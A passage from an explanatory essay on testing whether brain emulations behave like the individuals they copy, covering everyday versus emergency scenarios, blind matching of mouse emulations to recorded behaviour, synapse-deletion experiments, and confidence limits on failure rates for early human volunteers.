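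Emergencies may also be a poor test of whether a copy resembles a particular person. Turchin and Sitelew advise setting the copy's scene on a normal day, because extreme events, such as being newly resurrected, made it behave in ways that had little to do with Turchin's personality. If nearly everyone runs out of a burning building, a copy that also runs out gives little evidence of whom it resembles. Choices on which people differ, such as whether to go back for a pet, are more informative.

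Ideally, the editor would compare the copy with how Ruth behaves under the same pressure. If she is alive, the newspaper can expose her to the same insults and two-hour argument, but it can't bankrupt her to see how she copes. If she is dead, her friends or letters may describe how she behaved in a crisis. Without such evidence, the editor can still test whether the copy does things that would be unacceptable whoever did them, such as sending a reader's savings to a swindler. Passing this test shows that the copy avoided a particular harm, but it could still be quite unlike Ruth.

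### Animals before people

Researchers can test brain emulation on animals before trying it on people. Suppose they record how 20 mice explore, eat and learn, then scan the mice's brains and run a copy of each. A program trained only on the recordings then matches each copy to a mouse. Random matching would get one right on average. If the program gets 15 right, the copies have kept some of what distinguishes the mice from one another. If it gets only one or two right, the copies may behave like typical mice but not like the particular mice they came from.

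The researchers could then damage the copies, for example by deleting 0.1%, 1% or 10% of their synapses or adding false ones, and see when the matches begin to fail. This would show which errors matter most and suggest how accurate a human scan has to be. They could also test whether a mouse's copy remembers a maze the mouse learned before the scan.

Experimenters should compare each copy of a mouse's mind with the behaviour they recorded before the scan, because the scan destroys the brain and nobody can then find out what that mouse would have done in a new situation. They should withhold some of those records from the people who build the copies. The mouse's littermates can show only what mice of that kind usually do. Mouse trials also can't reveal whether a copy keeps a person's opinions, sense of humour or promises.

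The first human volunteers might be people who are already dying and have less to lose. Their illness and medication could affect their behaviour, so researchers would need recent recordings as well as older ones. Researchers would also have very few cases to learn from. If thirty mouse copies were made without a serious failure, the failure rate in mice could still be as high as about 10%, and the result would set no limit for people. The 10% figure is a 95% confidence limit, approximated as 3/n, where n is the number of copies. This approximation is too rough for very small numbers, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After three successful human copies, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%.
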